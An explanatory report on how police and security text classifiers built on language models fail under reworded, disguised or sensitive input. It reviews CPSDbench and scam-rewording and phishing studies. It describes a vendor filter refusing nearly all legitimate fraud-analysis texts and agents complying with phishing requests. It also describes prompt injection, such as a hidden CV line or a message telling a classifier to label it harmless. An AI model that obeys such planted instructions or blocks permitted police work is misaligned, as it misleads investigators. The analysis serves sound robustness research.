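# How reworded, disguised and sensitive text affects language-model classifiers in policing and public security

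## How language models sort police and security text, and how input can defeat them

A language-model classifier is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, set up to assign each text one of a fixed set of labels. Police forces and security agencies need to sort large amounts of text, such as incident logs, tips from the public, suspicious messages and posts from extremist forums. The labels might be "fraud" and "harmless", a list of crime types, or a grade for how strongly a log suggests that someone is mentally ill. Classifiers are attractive because there is so much text to sort. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that police narratives often contain far more detail than the tick-box fields beside them, and that reading thousands of them by hand costs too much.

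This material is difficult for a machine to handle, though, because some of its writers want to escape detection, much of it describes violence or abuse, and a lot of it contains legally protected names and addresses.

### From log entry to label

To classify a log, a program pastes it into a prompt, a block of plain-language instructions. The prompt usually describes the task, lists and defines the permitted labels, and specifies the form of the answer. The model then produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token a likely continuation of all the text before it. Finally, an ordinary program parses the reply by searching it for a permitted label and storing that label, and nobody reads the reply itself unless something breaks.

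Relins and Birks used prompts of this sort on logs from a British police force. They first prompt the model to pick out at most two quotations that suggest somebody in the log has mental health problems. If it finds none, it must reply "EVIDENCE: NONE", and work on that log stops. Otherwise, they prompt it to grade the quotations as strong, moderate or weak evidence. "Strong" requires a direct mention of mental ill health, such as a medication for it. They had to add exclusions to the definition of substance misuse, such as drug possession with no sign of active use, after the model made systematic mistakes. They warn that another model, or another force's logs, may need different corrections.

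### Prompting or fine-tuning

Instead of prompting a general model, developers can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned model is often a small encoder from the BERT family, which outputs a probability for each label rather than a written reply.

The number of labelled examples that fine-tuning needs depends on the task. Research summarised in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model needs about 100 on average to match a prompted one, but on two-label tasks it can need thousands to pull ahead. With enough examples, a small fine-tuned model can beat a much larger general one. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a 110-million-parameter encoder trained for text about political conflict beat DeepSeek V3.2, a general model roughly 6,200 times larger. Newer general models may have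 narrowed that gap in accuracy, but the gap in cost is harder to close. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found encoders ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster than prompted models.

Fine-tuned models do not always classify text better than prompted ones. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned model at judging sentiment, but most of them did worse than it on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific written guidelines. Police categories follow a force's own recording rules, so they probably resemble genre and topic more than sentiment.

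Relins and Birks had to keep their logs in a secure system with a single modest graphics card. They fine-tuned because the small models that fitted on it did not reliably follow the prompts without extra training.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 messages, of which 10 are fraudulent. The numbers here are invented.

| | Classifier's label: fraud | Classifier's label: harmless | Total |
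|---|---|---|---|
| Really fraud | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Really harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that get the right label: (6 + 81) / 100, or 87%. That looks respectable until one notices that a program which labels everything "harmless" would score 90%. Google's guide for machine-learning developers advises against using accuracy on lopsided data like this. The other common measures each isolate one part of the table:

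- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are fraud: 6 / 15, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of the fraud that the classifier catches: 6 / 10, or 60%.
- The false negative rate is the share of the fraud that it misses: 4 / 10, or 40%. It always equals 100% minus recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 9 / 90, or 10%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.48. A low value of either one drags it down.

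A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall, so someone has to decide which mistake is worse. Missing a threat to life is more serious than wasting an hour of an analyst's time.

Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the test set. With the same 60% recall and 10% false positive rate, the classifier's precision is 86% if half the messages are fraudulent, but only about 6% if one in a hundred is. At 6%, an officer reads 16 or 17 false alarms for every real case it flags. Researchers often build evenly balanced test sets, so a good published precision may be a poor guide to precision on a live inbox.

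### Wrong labels, refusals and unreadable replies

The table assumes that every reply contains a label the parser can read, but a prompted model may not provide one. The model may also give the wrong label. The model, or a filter in front of it, may refuse to give any label. Or the model may give the right answer in a form the parser can't read, such as a paragraph on why the message is probably a scam when the parser only recognizes the single word "fraud".

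A simple scoring script counts wrong labels, refusals and correct answers in an unexpected form as errors. Imagine two models that each score 70% on the same 100 messages. Model A mislabels 30. Model B mislabels 5, refuses to label 10, and labels 15 correctly but in a form the script doesn't recognize. A better parser would quickly raise model B's score to 85% but would not change model A's.

Leaving refusals out of the count creates the opposite problem by inflating accuracy. If a model refuses 20 messages out of 100 and labels 72 of the remaining 80 correctly, its accuracy is 90% on the messages it labelled but 72% on all 100. A live system also has to do something with the messages the model refuses to label. If it treats them as "harmless" by default, each refused fraudulent message becomes an unnoticed false negative. Careless parsing of the model's answers can also produce wrong labels,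 since a program that searches for "fraud" will also find it in "not fraud".

Some systems make the model choose from a fixed list of options, which prevents unreadable replies. The choice can still be wrong, as Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark of attacks on models that output decisions directly. The list can also include an option to give no label and pass the text to a person. This is called abstention, and it differs from refusal because the designers planned for it.

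### Who writes the difficult input

Adversarial rewording changes the words of a text so that a classifier mislabels it while its real purpose stays the same. The typical writer is a fraudster, who can change only so much because the victim must still understand the message. The practice is older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces it to work on spam filters in 2004. Evading a classifier need not take sophisticated methods. The taxonomy describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages, where researchers went through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature.

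Obfuscation changes how words look through misspellings, symbols, odd spacing or look-alike characters. Writers use it to get a message past a filter while keeping it readable to people. It works because a model receives text as tokens, and an edit that a person barely notices can break a familiar word into rare fragments, as Tran (2026) explains in *perturber*, a catalogue of text alterations from IBM. *Adversarial natural language processing*, a 2025 review by Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, sorts attacks by whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. Obfuscation is a character-level attack, while adversarial rewording changes words or sentences.

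Coded vocabulary consists of normally spelled words with a meaning that a group knows and outsiders do not. Members of extremist forums and people who advertise trafficking victims use it so that programs and police officers will misread what they write. Cleaning up the characters does not reveal the meaning, because the spelling is already normal. A human reviewer who does not know the term will miss it too. Groups also develop such language without intending to conceal anything, simply by talking to each other.

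Prompt injection is text within the material a model is given to assess that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. The equivalent in policing would be a message containing an instruction to label it harmless. The writer of such a message wants a specific wrong label, while someone who rewords a text to evade a filter may accept any wrong label.

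A model that resists rewording can still be vulnerable to injection. Lan and colleagues tested one small model that got only 11.4% of reworded or otherwise altered texts wrong, the lowest rate among the 24 models not used to select the attacks. The same model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55.3% of the injection attempts.

Sensitive content is text about violence, abuse, drugs, fraud or similar matters that can trigger a model's safety mechanisms. Victims giving statements and officers recording them write such text, and they want it read accurately. Criminals write it too, but a model can refuse the text even when nobody involved intends harm.

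Input can also contain noise that no one intends. Control-room staff and officers add to an incident log while the incident is still going on, so it fills up with private shorthand, half-sentences and overlapping updates. Redaction can also remove words needed to choose the right label. The force that worked with Relins and Birks removed every word that was not on an approved list before the researchers saw the logs, and this may have included such words.

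A typing error and a deliberate misspelling can look identical, but the intention matters. A fraudster whose message is caught can try another version, whereas an officer's typing errors do not change in response to the classifier. An error rate measured on accidental errors is therefore a poor forecast of how well a classifier will perform against people who adapt their text to evade it.

### Two meanings of "sensitive data"

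Writers in this field use "sensitive data" to mean two different things. In *CPSDBench*, a test built for Chinese police work, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2024) use it for material such as violent or terrorist content. Relins and Birks use it for logs full of names, addresses and telephone numbers. Clearer terms are "sensitive content" for the first and "personal records" for the second.

Sensitive content can stop a model from giving a label, while personal records restrict which models may see the text and may rule out every commercial service that runs on someone else's computers. A log of a domestic assault usually contains both, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. Removing the names leaves the violence in the text, and a model that can process violent content may run in a data centre where the names cannot be sent.

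### What makes a robustness test fair

To show that a disguise defeats a classifier, a researcher needs to give the same model the original and disguised versions of each text under the same conditions. If the plain and disguised messages are different texts, the disguised ones may have been harder to classify to begin with. Only originals that the model labelled correctly should count, because the disguise can't have caused an error the model was already making. It also helps to run the unaltered text twice, because many models choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers change even without a disguise.

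Comparing a model's answers to each question before and after a change in wording shows effects that average accuracy can miss. When Tran replaced words in a set of science questions with easily confused ones, average accuracy hardly changed for any model. But around fifty of each model's answers changed, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

The other requirement is label preservation, meaning that the altered text must still deserve its original label. If it doesn't, the classifier isn't wrong to change its answer. Researchers often overlook this. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which an attack program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A classifier that then calls the review positive is right. Shaw and colleagues describe word-level attacks as leaving the overall meaning unchanged, but their example swaps "excellent"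 for "terrible".

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed altered and original reviews to 378 people. Participants disagreed with the official label on 28% of the altered reviews, but this somewhat overstates the effect of the alterations, because they also disagreed on 11% of the originals. The difference is about 17 percentage points.

Checking makes a larger difference in *DecisionRobust*. On the model that Lan and colleagues used to build their attacks, at least one alteration succeeded for 69.7% of the texts. The figure fell to 36.6% when they counted only alterations after which two other language models still gave the right answer. The true rate may lie between the two, since this check also excludes alterations good enough to cause errors in the checking models as well.

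Human checkers avoid that trap, but they need to understand the text they are judging. For a reworded scam message, they need to check whether it still tries to get money or personal details out of the reader, because a version too mild to do so is no longer a scam. A checker who doesn't know a group's language is nearly useless for judging its coded vocabulary.

A program that labels everything "harmless" would never change its answer, however the text was disguised, so stability alone does not show that a program classifies well. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for models that grade other models' output, therefore combines edits that should not change the answer with edits that should reverse it.

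## CPSDbench: a test built for Chinese police work

In February 2024 Tong and colleagues published CPSDbench, a set of twelve tasks for measuring how well language models handle Chinese police text. The team came from the People's Public Security University of China (which trains police officers), Tsinghua University, and institutes of the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the country's police). They argued that medicine, law and finance already had benchmarks but police work did not. They also thought existing benchmarks might leave out what makes police text hard, such as violent or terrorist content and text altered to fool a model.

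CPSDbench turned out to reveal a good deal about refusals and unreadable replies, and very little about disguise.

### The four sorting tasks

In four of the twelve tasks, the model assigns a label:

- Sentiment: 600 posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, with 200 each of positive, negative and neutral.
- Rumours: 400 texts with two possible labels.
- Telecom fraud: 400 texts with two possible labels.
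- Police incidents: 400 reports in four categories.

In the other eight, models extract details from drug and fraud cases, answer questions about cases and police knowledge, or write summaries, reports and legal analyses.

The tasks match how Chinese police divide their work. Cyber police track public reactions to events and look for online rumours, while anti-fraud centres under the criminal police filter suspected scams and issue warnings. Police in many other countries would not routinely grade the mood of social media posts, so an average over all four tasks would mean little to them. The fraud and incident scores are more widely useful.

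Tong and colleagues kept the sets small because commercial models are expensive to run, so small differences in score can't reliably rank the models. On 400 texts, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. GPT-4 scored 86% on fraud and ChatGLM-4, a Chinese commercial model, scored 84%, a difference too small to show which is better.

### Scores below chance

The table shows the accuracy of four of the models. XVERSE is an open Chinese model, shown here in versions with 65 billion and 13 billion parameters. Spark is a commercial model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK.

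| Model | Sentiment | Rumours | Telecom fraud | Police incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 100% |
| XVERSE 65B | 71.0% | 81.8% | 49.3% | 9.3% |
| XVERSE 13B | 67.3% | 74.8% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| iFLYTEK Spark 3.0 | 65.5% | 71.8% | 0.25% | 98.8% |

GPT-4 was the strongest model at sorting text and classified all 400 incidents correctly, so the incident task was already too easy in 2024 to separate the best models. The task had only four categories, while a force's real list of crime types is usually much longer. The shorthand and half-sentences that Relins and Birks found in British logs would probably also make sorting harder.

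The very low scores are more informative. Choosing among the four labels at random would get about 25% of the incidents right. XVERSE 65B got 9.3%, or 37 out of 400, while the smaller version of the same model got 96.8%. The larger model probably didn't understand incident reports that much worse. A likelier reason is that most of its replies contained no label that the scoring script could read, although a model can also score far below chance by systematically swapping labels. Atom-1B, the smallest model in the test, shows the same pattern on rumours, scoring 6% where random guessing would get 50%.

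Spark's fraud score is the most extreme. It labelled one message out of 400 correctly, although it did well on incidents.

### What went wrong

Tong and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. Some models refused to answer because the text set off a safety mechanism. Some answered in the wrong format. Small models such as Atom-1B often failed to understand the instructions, and in writing tasks might repeat the prompt. Other models gave a readable answer that was wrong, for example by leaving out a key name or using one label far too often.

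Spark's fraud score belongs to the first type. iFLYTEK's service reviews what users submit, and this review blocked nearly every fraud message. Something in those messages more specific than their police subject matter must have triggered it, because Spark sorted incidents almost perfectly and scored above GPT-4 at writing police case reports. An input filter may be unable to distinguish an officer checking a scam message from a criminal improving one.

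The paper gives two different figures for Spark's accuracy. The table lists 0.0025, which is 0.25% or one message in 400, while the text says 2.5%, which would be ten messages. This is probably a decimal conversion error, and it makes no practical difference because Spark refused nearly everything either way.

The number of models also varies, from nine in the introduction to ten in the methods section and twelve in the list of models. The fullest results tables have fourteen rows because XVERSE and Atom each appear in two sizes. The counts of nine and ten may be left over from earlier drafts.

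### How much the answer format matters

The Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot sometimes added explanations when the prompt called for a short answer. To measure the effect, Tong and colleagues rescored the four sorting tasks with lenient matching, which accepts a right answer in the wrong format. Accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points for some models, including ChatGLM, Gemini and XVERSE.

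That is a large effect for something unrelated to understanding the text. On rumours, the gap between GPT-4 and Atom-7B, a far smaller model, was only 19 points under strict scoring. A police force that chose a model by its strict scores might reject a good one because of a problem that a programmer could fix in an afternoon.

The strict score is still useful because it estimates the results a police force would get if it connected the model to a simple parser and changed nothing else. The lenient score can be too high because loose matching sometimes accepts wrong answers.

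CPSDbench's main score for the extraction tasks gives some credit for near matches. A program first looks for an exact match between the model's answer and the correct one. If there is none, it computes the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and accepts the answer as a fuzzy match if the two strings are similar enough. The final score is α × exact score + (1 − α) × fuzzy score, where α sets how much exactness counts. A model that puts "around" in front of the correct time can therefore still get credit. Names and sums of money in fraud cases had to match exactly, which makes sense because a surname with one wrong character may belong to somebody else.

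Fine-tuning is another way to deal with bad formatting. In *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2025) worked with 4,933 announcements that Chinese police had posted on Weibo. Annotators filled in 15 fields for each one, such as the province, the type of case and the number of deaths. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to produce the same fields in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

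The trained model did significantly better than the same model without the training. It correctly identified whether anyone had died 98.4% of the time and gave the exact number of deaths 95.3% of the time. If few of the announcements involve a death, a model could score well on both measures by always answering "none". Police also write these announcements for the public, so they are probably tidier than internal logs.

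### The lean towards "malicious"

Wrong answers in a readable format are harder to fix. In the fraud task, Tong and colleagues found that models tended to overuse the label "malicious", which they warned could produce many false positives in practice. Atom-1B instead labelled too many messages normal. In the sentiment task, most models tended to label posts positive or negative rather than neutral.

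Accuracy alone doesn't show this kind of lean. GPT-4 misclassified 56 of the 400 texts in the fraud test, an accuracy of 86%, but the harm depends on whether those mistakes were false alarms or missed scams. Suppose half the texts were fraudulent. If every mistake were a false alarm, GPT-4 would have caught all the fraud but wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless messages. If every mistake were a missed scam, it would have raised no false alarms but missed 28% of the fraud.

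### Does CPSDbench show a weakness on sensitive and adversarial text?

Tong and colleagues conclude from little evidence that models do well on most police tasks but have limitations with sensitive data and adversarial samples.

The claim about sensitive data rests largely on refusals, especially Spark's. GPT-4 and ChatGLM-4 had no such trouble with the same 400 messages, and neither did the Chinese models MiniMax and Baichuan2, which both got about 80% of them right. The result shows that one company's filter made its product useless for a particular police task. That matters to buyers, but it doesn't show that sensitive content makes models in general less accurate. Showing that would require comparing a model's accuracy on sensitive and harmless texts of similar difficulty, with refusals counted separately. A company can also change its filter without changing the model, so even the result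 for Spark could have gone out of date quickly.

The claim about adversarial samples is weaker still. The authors describe the fraud messages as adversarial, which is fair enough, since scammers do try to get past filters. But CPSDbench doesn't include plain and disguised versions of the same message, so a low fraud score could come from disguise, refusals, formatting, or messages that would be hard to judge in any wording. GPT-4, MiniMax and Baichuan2 each scored three to four points lower on fraud than on rumours. With 400 texts in each task, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the tasks differ in much more than disguise.

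The scores are also old. The journal version by Tong and colleagues is in a 2025 issue of the *International Journal of Data Science and Analytics*, which can make the results look newer than they are. GPT-4 and its 2024 rivals are now several generations behind, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current models. The scores are therefore no guide to which model a force should use today, though the types of failure are more likely to have lasted.

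### Newer fraud tests with harder negatives

Researchers have since built other police benchmarks, but most measure something different. The closest in content is PoliLegal, a set of 2,000 real samples described in *PoliLegalLM* (2026), which introduces a Chinese model for political and legal work. The samples come mainly from records such as government hotline logs and police incident reports. The tasks include classifying events, summarising them and assessing risk.

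The most interesting change in test design has been in fraud detection. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), some of them from the same police university as Tong, built *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, which pairs simulated scam calls with lawful calls that start the same way. AI agents developed summaries of real fraud cases into branching phone conversations. In one branch the caller might push the other person towards a risky action outside official channels, while in another the caller keeps verification within those channels. Both branches have the same people, setting and alarming language at the start, so a classifier has to distinguish them by what the caller eventually does. A speech synthesiser then turned the dialogues into audio. The test has two monthly editions so far, June and July, each with 600 fraudulent and 300 lawful calls in Chinese.

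The lawful counterparts made the task much harder. Liu and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers and measured them with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the fraud and harmless labels. All three scored a perfect 1.0 both when the harmless calls were about unrelated subjects and when they were ordinary telecom service calls. They scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when the harmless calls were the lawful counterparts.

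An older set of fraud calls, *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (2025), was nearly as easy as the unrelated calls. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on little more than word frequencies, and it scored 0.995 on transcripts from that set. A good score on a fraud benchmark may therefore mean only that a model can tell scam vocabulary from everyday talk. The same could be true of CPSDbench, depending on how closely its harmless messages resemble its fraudulent ones.

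Language models did badly on the new calls, mostly because they flagged too many as fraud. Liu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of model, input type (audio or transcript) and prompt language on each edition. In June, 11 combinations labelled practically every call as fraud, and in July 15 did. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.7-Max did so in both months. Tong and colleagues had found the same tendency in 2024, but it was much weaker.

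A program that labels every call as fraud can still get a respectable score. Two thirds of the calls are fraudulent, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1), or 0.80. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fraudulent calls caught and the share of harmless calls passed. The same program's balanced accuracy is 50%, however common fraud is in the test set.

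Some of the model results look unreliable, however. In June, Claude Sonnet 4 has a fraud F1 of zero and an accuracy of 33.3%, which is what a model would get by marking all 900 calls as harmless. In July, its scores match those of a model that marks every call as fraud. A complete reversal on two sets built in the same way looks more like a technical fault than the model's real behaviour. The June results also show it catching 33% of the fraud, which is impossible with an F1 of zero.

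The labels are debatable too. Ten experts each reviewed 100 items and, on average, agreed with the corrected labels only 79% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous calls, though ambiguity doesn't excuse a model that flags everything.

The paired calls do not test disguise either, since the right label changes from one call to its counterpart.

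### Newer tests of dispatch and police advice

Refusals and unclear replies were rare when Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models simulated emergency calls in English and Mandarin for *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. The models had to assign each call one of five priority levels, adapted from a system that American call centres use. If a reply was not exactly one of the five labels, a second model either extracted a label from it or recorded it as refused or unclear. The test produced 19,800 replies, and no more than 0.4% were recorded as refused or unclear in any part of it, even though the calls included stabbings and hostage-takings.

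That is far below Spark's near-total refusal of fraud messages, but the two tests are not directly comparable because Spark was not among the 11 models and the researchers wrote the calls themselves. The low figure also excludes badly formatted replies that the second model recovered, so a police force with a stricter parser would lose more replies.

Guey and colleagues looked mainly for demographic bias, using pairs of calls that were identical except for one detail, such as whether the caller mentioned a suspect's Muslim dress. Such details moved the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels when the call described violence in progress, but by 0.207 levels when the right priority was less clear, as with someone loitering near a monument. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from the less clear calls.

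This may also matter for adversarial rewording. The models were easiest to sway when the rest of the text was ambiguous, and a scammer who disguises a message as routine customer service is trying to create such ambiguity. The experiment did not test this, though, and its callers were not trying to hide anything.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks that language models could do in England and Wales and 17 risks of using them, with more than 40 examples of how those risks could harm a case. It does not involve classification or score any models.

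Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, score models on the quality of their advice. Their framework, Police Action Scenarios, gives a model a situation an officer might face and compares its answer with one from local experts or training materials. For the first trial, they drew 75 questions from Korean police manuals and asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude to answer them without access to the manuals. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and police experts also rated them as a check. The manuals' answers averaged 3.88 overall, compared with 3.06 for Gemini, 2.83 for Claude and 2.69 for GPT-4.

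The models' text was about as readable as the manuals but much less accurate. GPT-4, for example, scored 2.60 for factual accuracy, while the manuals scored 4.15. Lee and colleagues warn that an answer with no false statements can still lead to an unlawful arrest if it leaves out a required procedure. A benchmark that only checks labels would not detect such an omission.

The size of the gap is less certain. The questions came from the manuals, and the rating model was given the reference answer alongside each answer it rated, which probably favoured the manuals. Its ratings also agreed only moderately with the experts'. On the five criteria that Lee and colleagues kept, the rank correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the order.

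## Scam messages reworded to look legitimate

CPSDbench did not compare plain scams with reworded ones. Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), a team led by researchers at Virginia Tech, made that comparison in *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, published in December 2024. They tested three language models on about 1,200 messages: 530 scams, 544 harmless messages and 126 scams that GPT-4 had reworded.

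The researchers took the messages from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site, and ScamWarners, a website about scams, and labelled them by hand. They told GPT-4 to rewrite the scams in a neutral, professional tone, leaving out common warning signs such as urgency but keeping the core of the offer.

Chang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all several generations old. They used zero-shot prompts, which contain only instructions, and few-shot prompts, which add some labelled examples. The example scams in the few-shot prompts were either ordinary or reworded.

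### How much the rewording helped

These are the few-shot results:

| Model | Scams tested | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | Reworded | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | Reworded | Reworded | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Original | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
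| Claude 3 Haiku | Reworded | Ordinary | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Reworded | Reworded | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reworded | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reworded | Reworded | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

With ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 82% of the original scams but only 67% of the reworded ones. Reworded examples raised its recall on the reworded scams to 77%.

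The examples did not help Llama. Its recall rose slightly, but its precision dropped from 0.58 to 0.51 and its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.59. The examples may have made Llama more likely to flag bland, businesslike messages in general, including harmless ones. A fall in accuracy this small could also be due to chance on a test of this size.

Even for GPT-3.5, the benefit of the new examples depended on the type of scam. They raised its accuracy on reworded finance scams from 0.79 to 0.87, close to the 0.88 it scored on the originals. Its accuracy on reworded romance scams stayed at 0.81, well below the 0.92 it scored on the originals. Chang and colleagues point out that the reworded examples were about finance. Examples therefore seem to help mainly against scams that resemble them, and fraudsters can write other kinds.

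The paper compares average scores on 530 original scams and 126 reworded ones, not each reworded scam with its original, so some of the drop in scores may come from which scams GPT-4 reworded. Claude and Llama also have identical scores on the original scams, to two decimal places on every measure. This is more likely a copying error than a coincidence, so the size of the drop is uncertain for at least one of them.

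There is still little doubt about the general finding. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) also reported that every detector it covered was notably less accurate on rephrased emails.

### High recall from flagging almost everything

With zero-shot prompts, the models appear to catch far more scams, but many of the messages they flagged were not scams. Recall on the original scams was 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.96 for Llama and 0.97 for Claude, while precision was only 0.65, 0.53 and 0.51, respectively.

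Claude and Llama came close to flagging everything, which on a balanced test set gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. For such a set, the false positive rate follows from the other two figures:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For Claude this gives 0.97 × 0.49 / 0.51, or 93% of the harmless messages flagged. Llama flagged about 85% of them and GPT-3.5 about 48%. Chang and colleagues do not report the proportion of scam and harmless messages in each test set, but most of their accuracy figures are consistent with an equal split.

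The zero-shot results cover only the original scams. Claude would probably have caught nearly all the reworded ones too, because it flagged most messages, including 93% of the harmless ones. That would have looked like robustness, but the classifier produced too many false positives to be useful.

A later experiment on stronger models, reported in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off. The researchers started with 200 phishing emails that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 had all labelled correctly. GPT-4o reworded them in professional language, with instructions to keep every request from the original. Removing failed rewrites left 189 matched pairs. The researchers measured false alarms separately, on 170 harmless emails.

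| Model | Reworded phishing missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.4% |

Grok-3 missed no phishing emails, but it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. Claude raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most phishing. Three models are too few to establish a general trade-off, but a claim that a model resists rewording is of little use without the model's false positive rate on ordinary email.

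### What the rates mean for 100,000 messages

Suppose a police force uses GPT-3.5 with a few-shot prompt to classify 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. By the formula above, GPT-3.5's false positive rate was about 9% with ordinary examples and about 10.5% with reworded ones. The table assumes that the fraudsters reword either all of their messages or none.

| | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
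|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scams, ordinary examples | 820 | 180 | 8,910 | 92% |
| Reworded scams, ordinary examples | 670 | 330 | 8,910 | 93% |
| Reworded scams, reworded examples | 770 | 230 | about 10,400 | 93% |

Rewording nearly doubles the number of frauds that get through, from 180 to 330. But the total number of alerts falls only slightly, from 9,730 to 9,580, so officers would be unlikely to notice the problem from their workload. To detect it, they would need to check a sample of the messages the classifier passed as harmless.

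Adding reworded examples catches 100 more frauds but also causes about 1,500 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if an alert only triggers an automatic warning to the recipient, but it is harder to justify if an officer has to read every alert.

In all three cases, more than nine in ten alerts are false. The false positive rate is a bigger problem for this force than the rewording.

### Tests on current models

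Newer models have largely solved the old tests. In October 2026, *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested email agents, models that read a user's messages and decide what to do with them. An agent counted as detecting a phishing email if it chose to report, archive, ignore or unsubscribe from it. Six agents, including ones built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, detected every phishing email from the public collections. But many of those emails were nearly twenty years old, and the models may have seen some of them in training.

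Tan and colleagues then had a language model write new phishing emails and refine its approach based on each agent's responses. This is closer to what a real fraudster can do than a single round of rewriting. The agents now differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every phishing email, including those designed for the other five agents, but Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 missed many and often did what the emails asked. Of nine other models in a further test, four detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45% of the harmful requests.

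In a smaller comparison, phishing emails written to a general recipe got past GPT-5.4 75% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash a third of the time. These emails mostly presented the harmful request as part of work already under way. When Tan and colleagues replaced that framing with urgency and appeals to authority, both models detected every email. Some current models thus still depend on the warning signs that Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove in 2024. The percentages are rough, since they appear to rest on about a dozen phishing emails per condition.

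Current models also miss scams that nobody has reworded for a test. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. They asked models whether each text looked like a scam, as a member of the public might. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams, while Llama 3.3, an older open model, missed 6.9% and flagged only 0.5% of harmless texts.

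That false positive rate would probably be higher in a real inbox, because the harmless texts were conversations on general topics, not genuine bank alerts or delivery notices.

False alarms were much more common in a November 2026 test by Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*. They compared Jev 1.13, a model that outputs decisions instead of prose, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick on 1,500 emails. Jev did best, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.71, which means it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails. The systems received the sender's address, the subject line and a few measurements, including an urgency score and a count of spelling errors, but not the body of the email. A fraudster can easily use a language model to change the urgency score and the number of spelling errors.

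### When the text cannot settle the question

A reworded scam message is a fair test of a classifier only if it is still a scam. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove payment demands and unusual requests for information from scam messages, but they do not report having people check that the results were still scams. One of their reworded job offers describes a paid internship and asks only for a CV, as many honest employers do. It counts as a scam because of who sent the original and what that person planned to do next, neither of which appears in the text.

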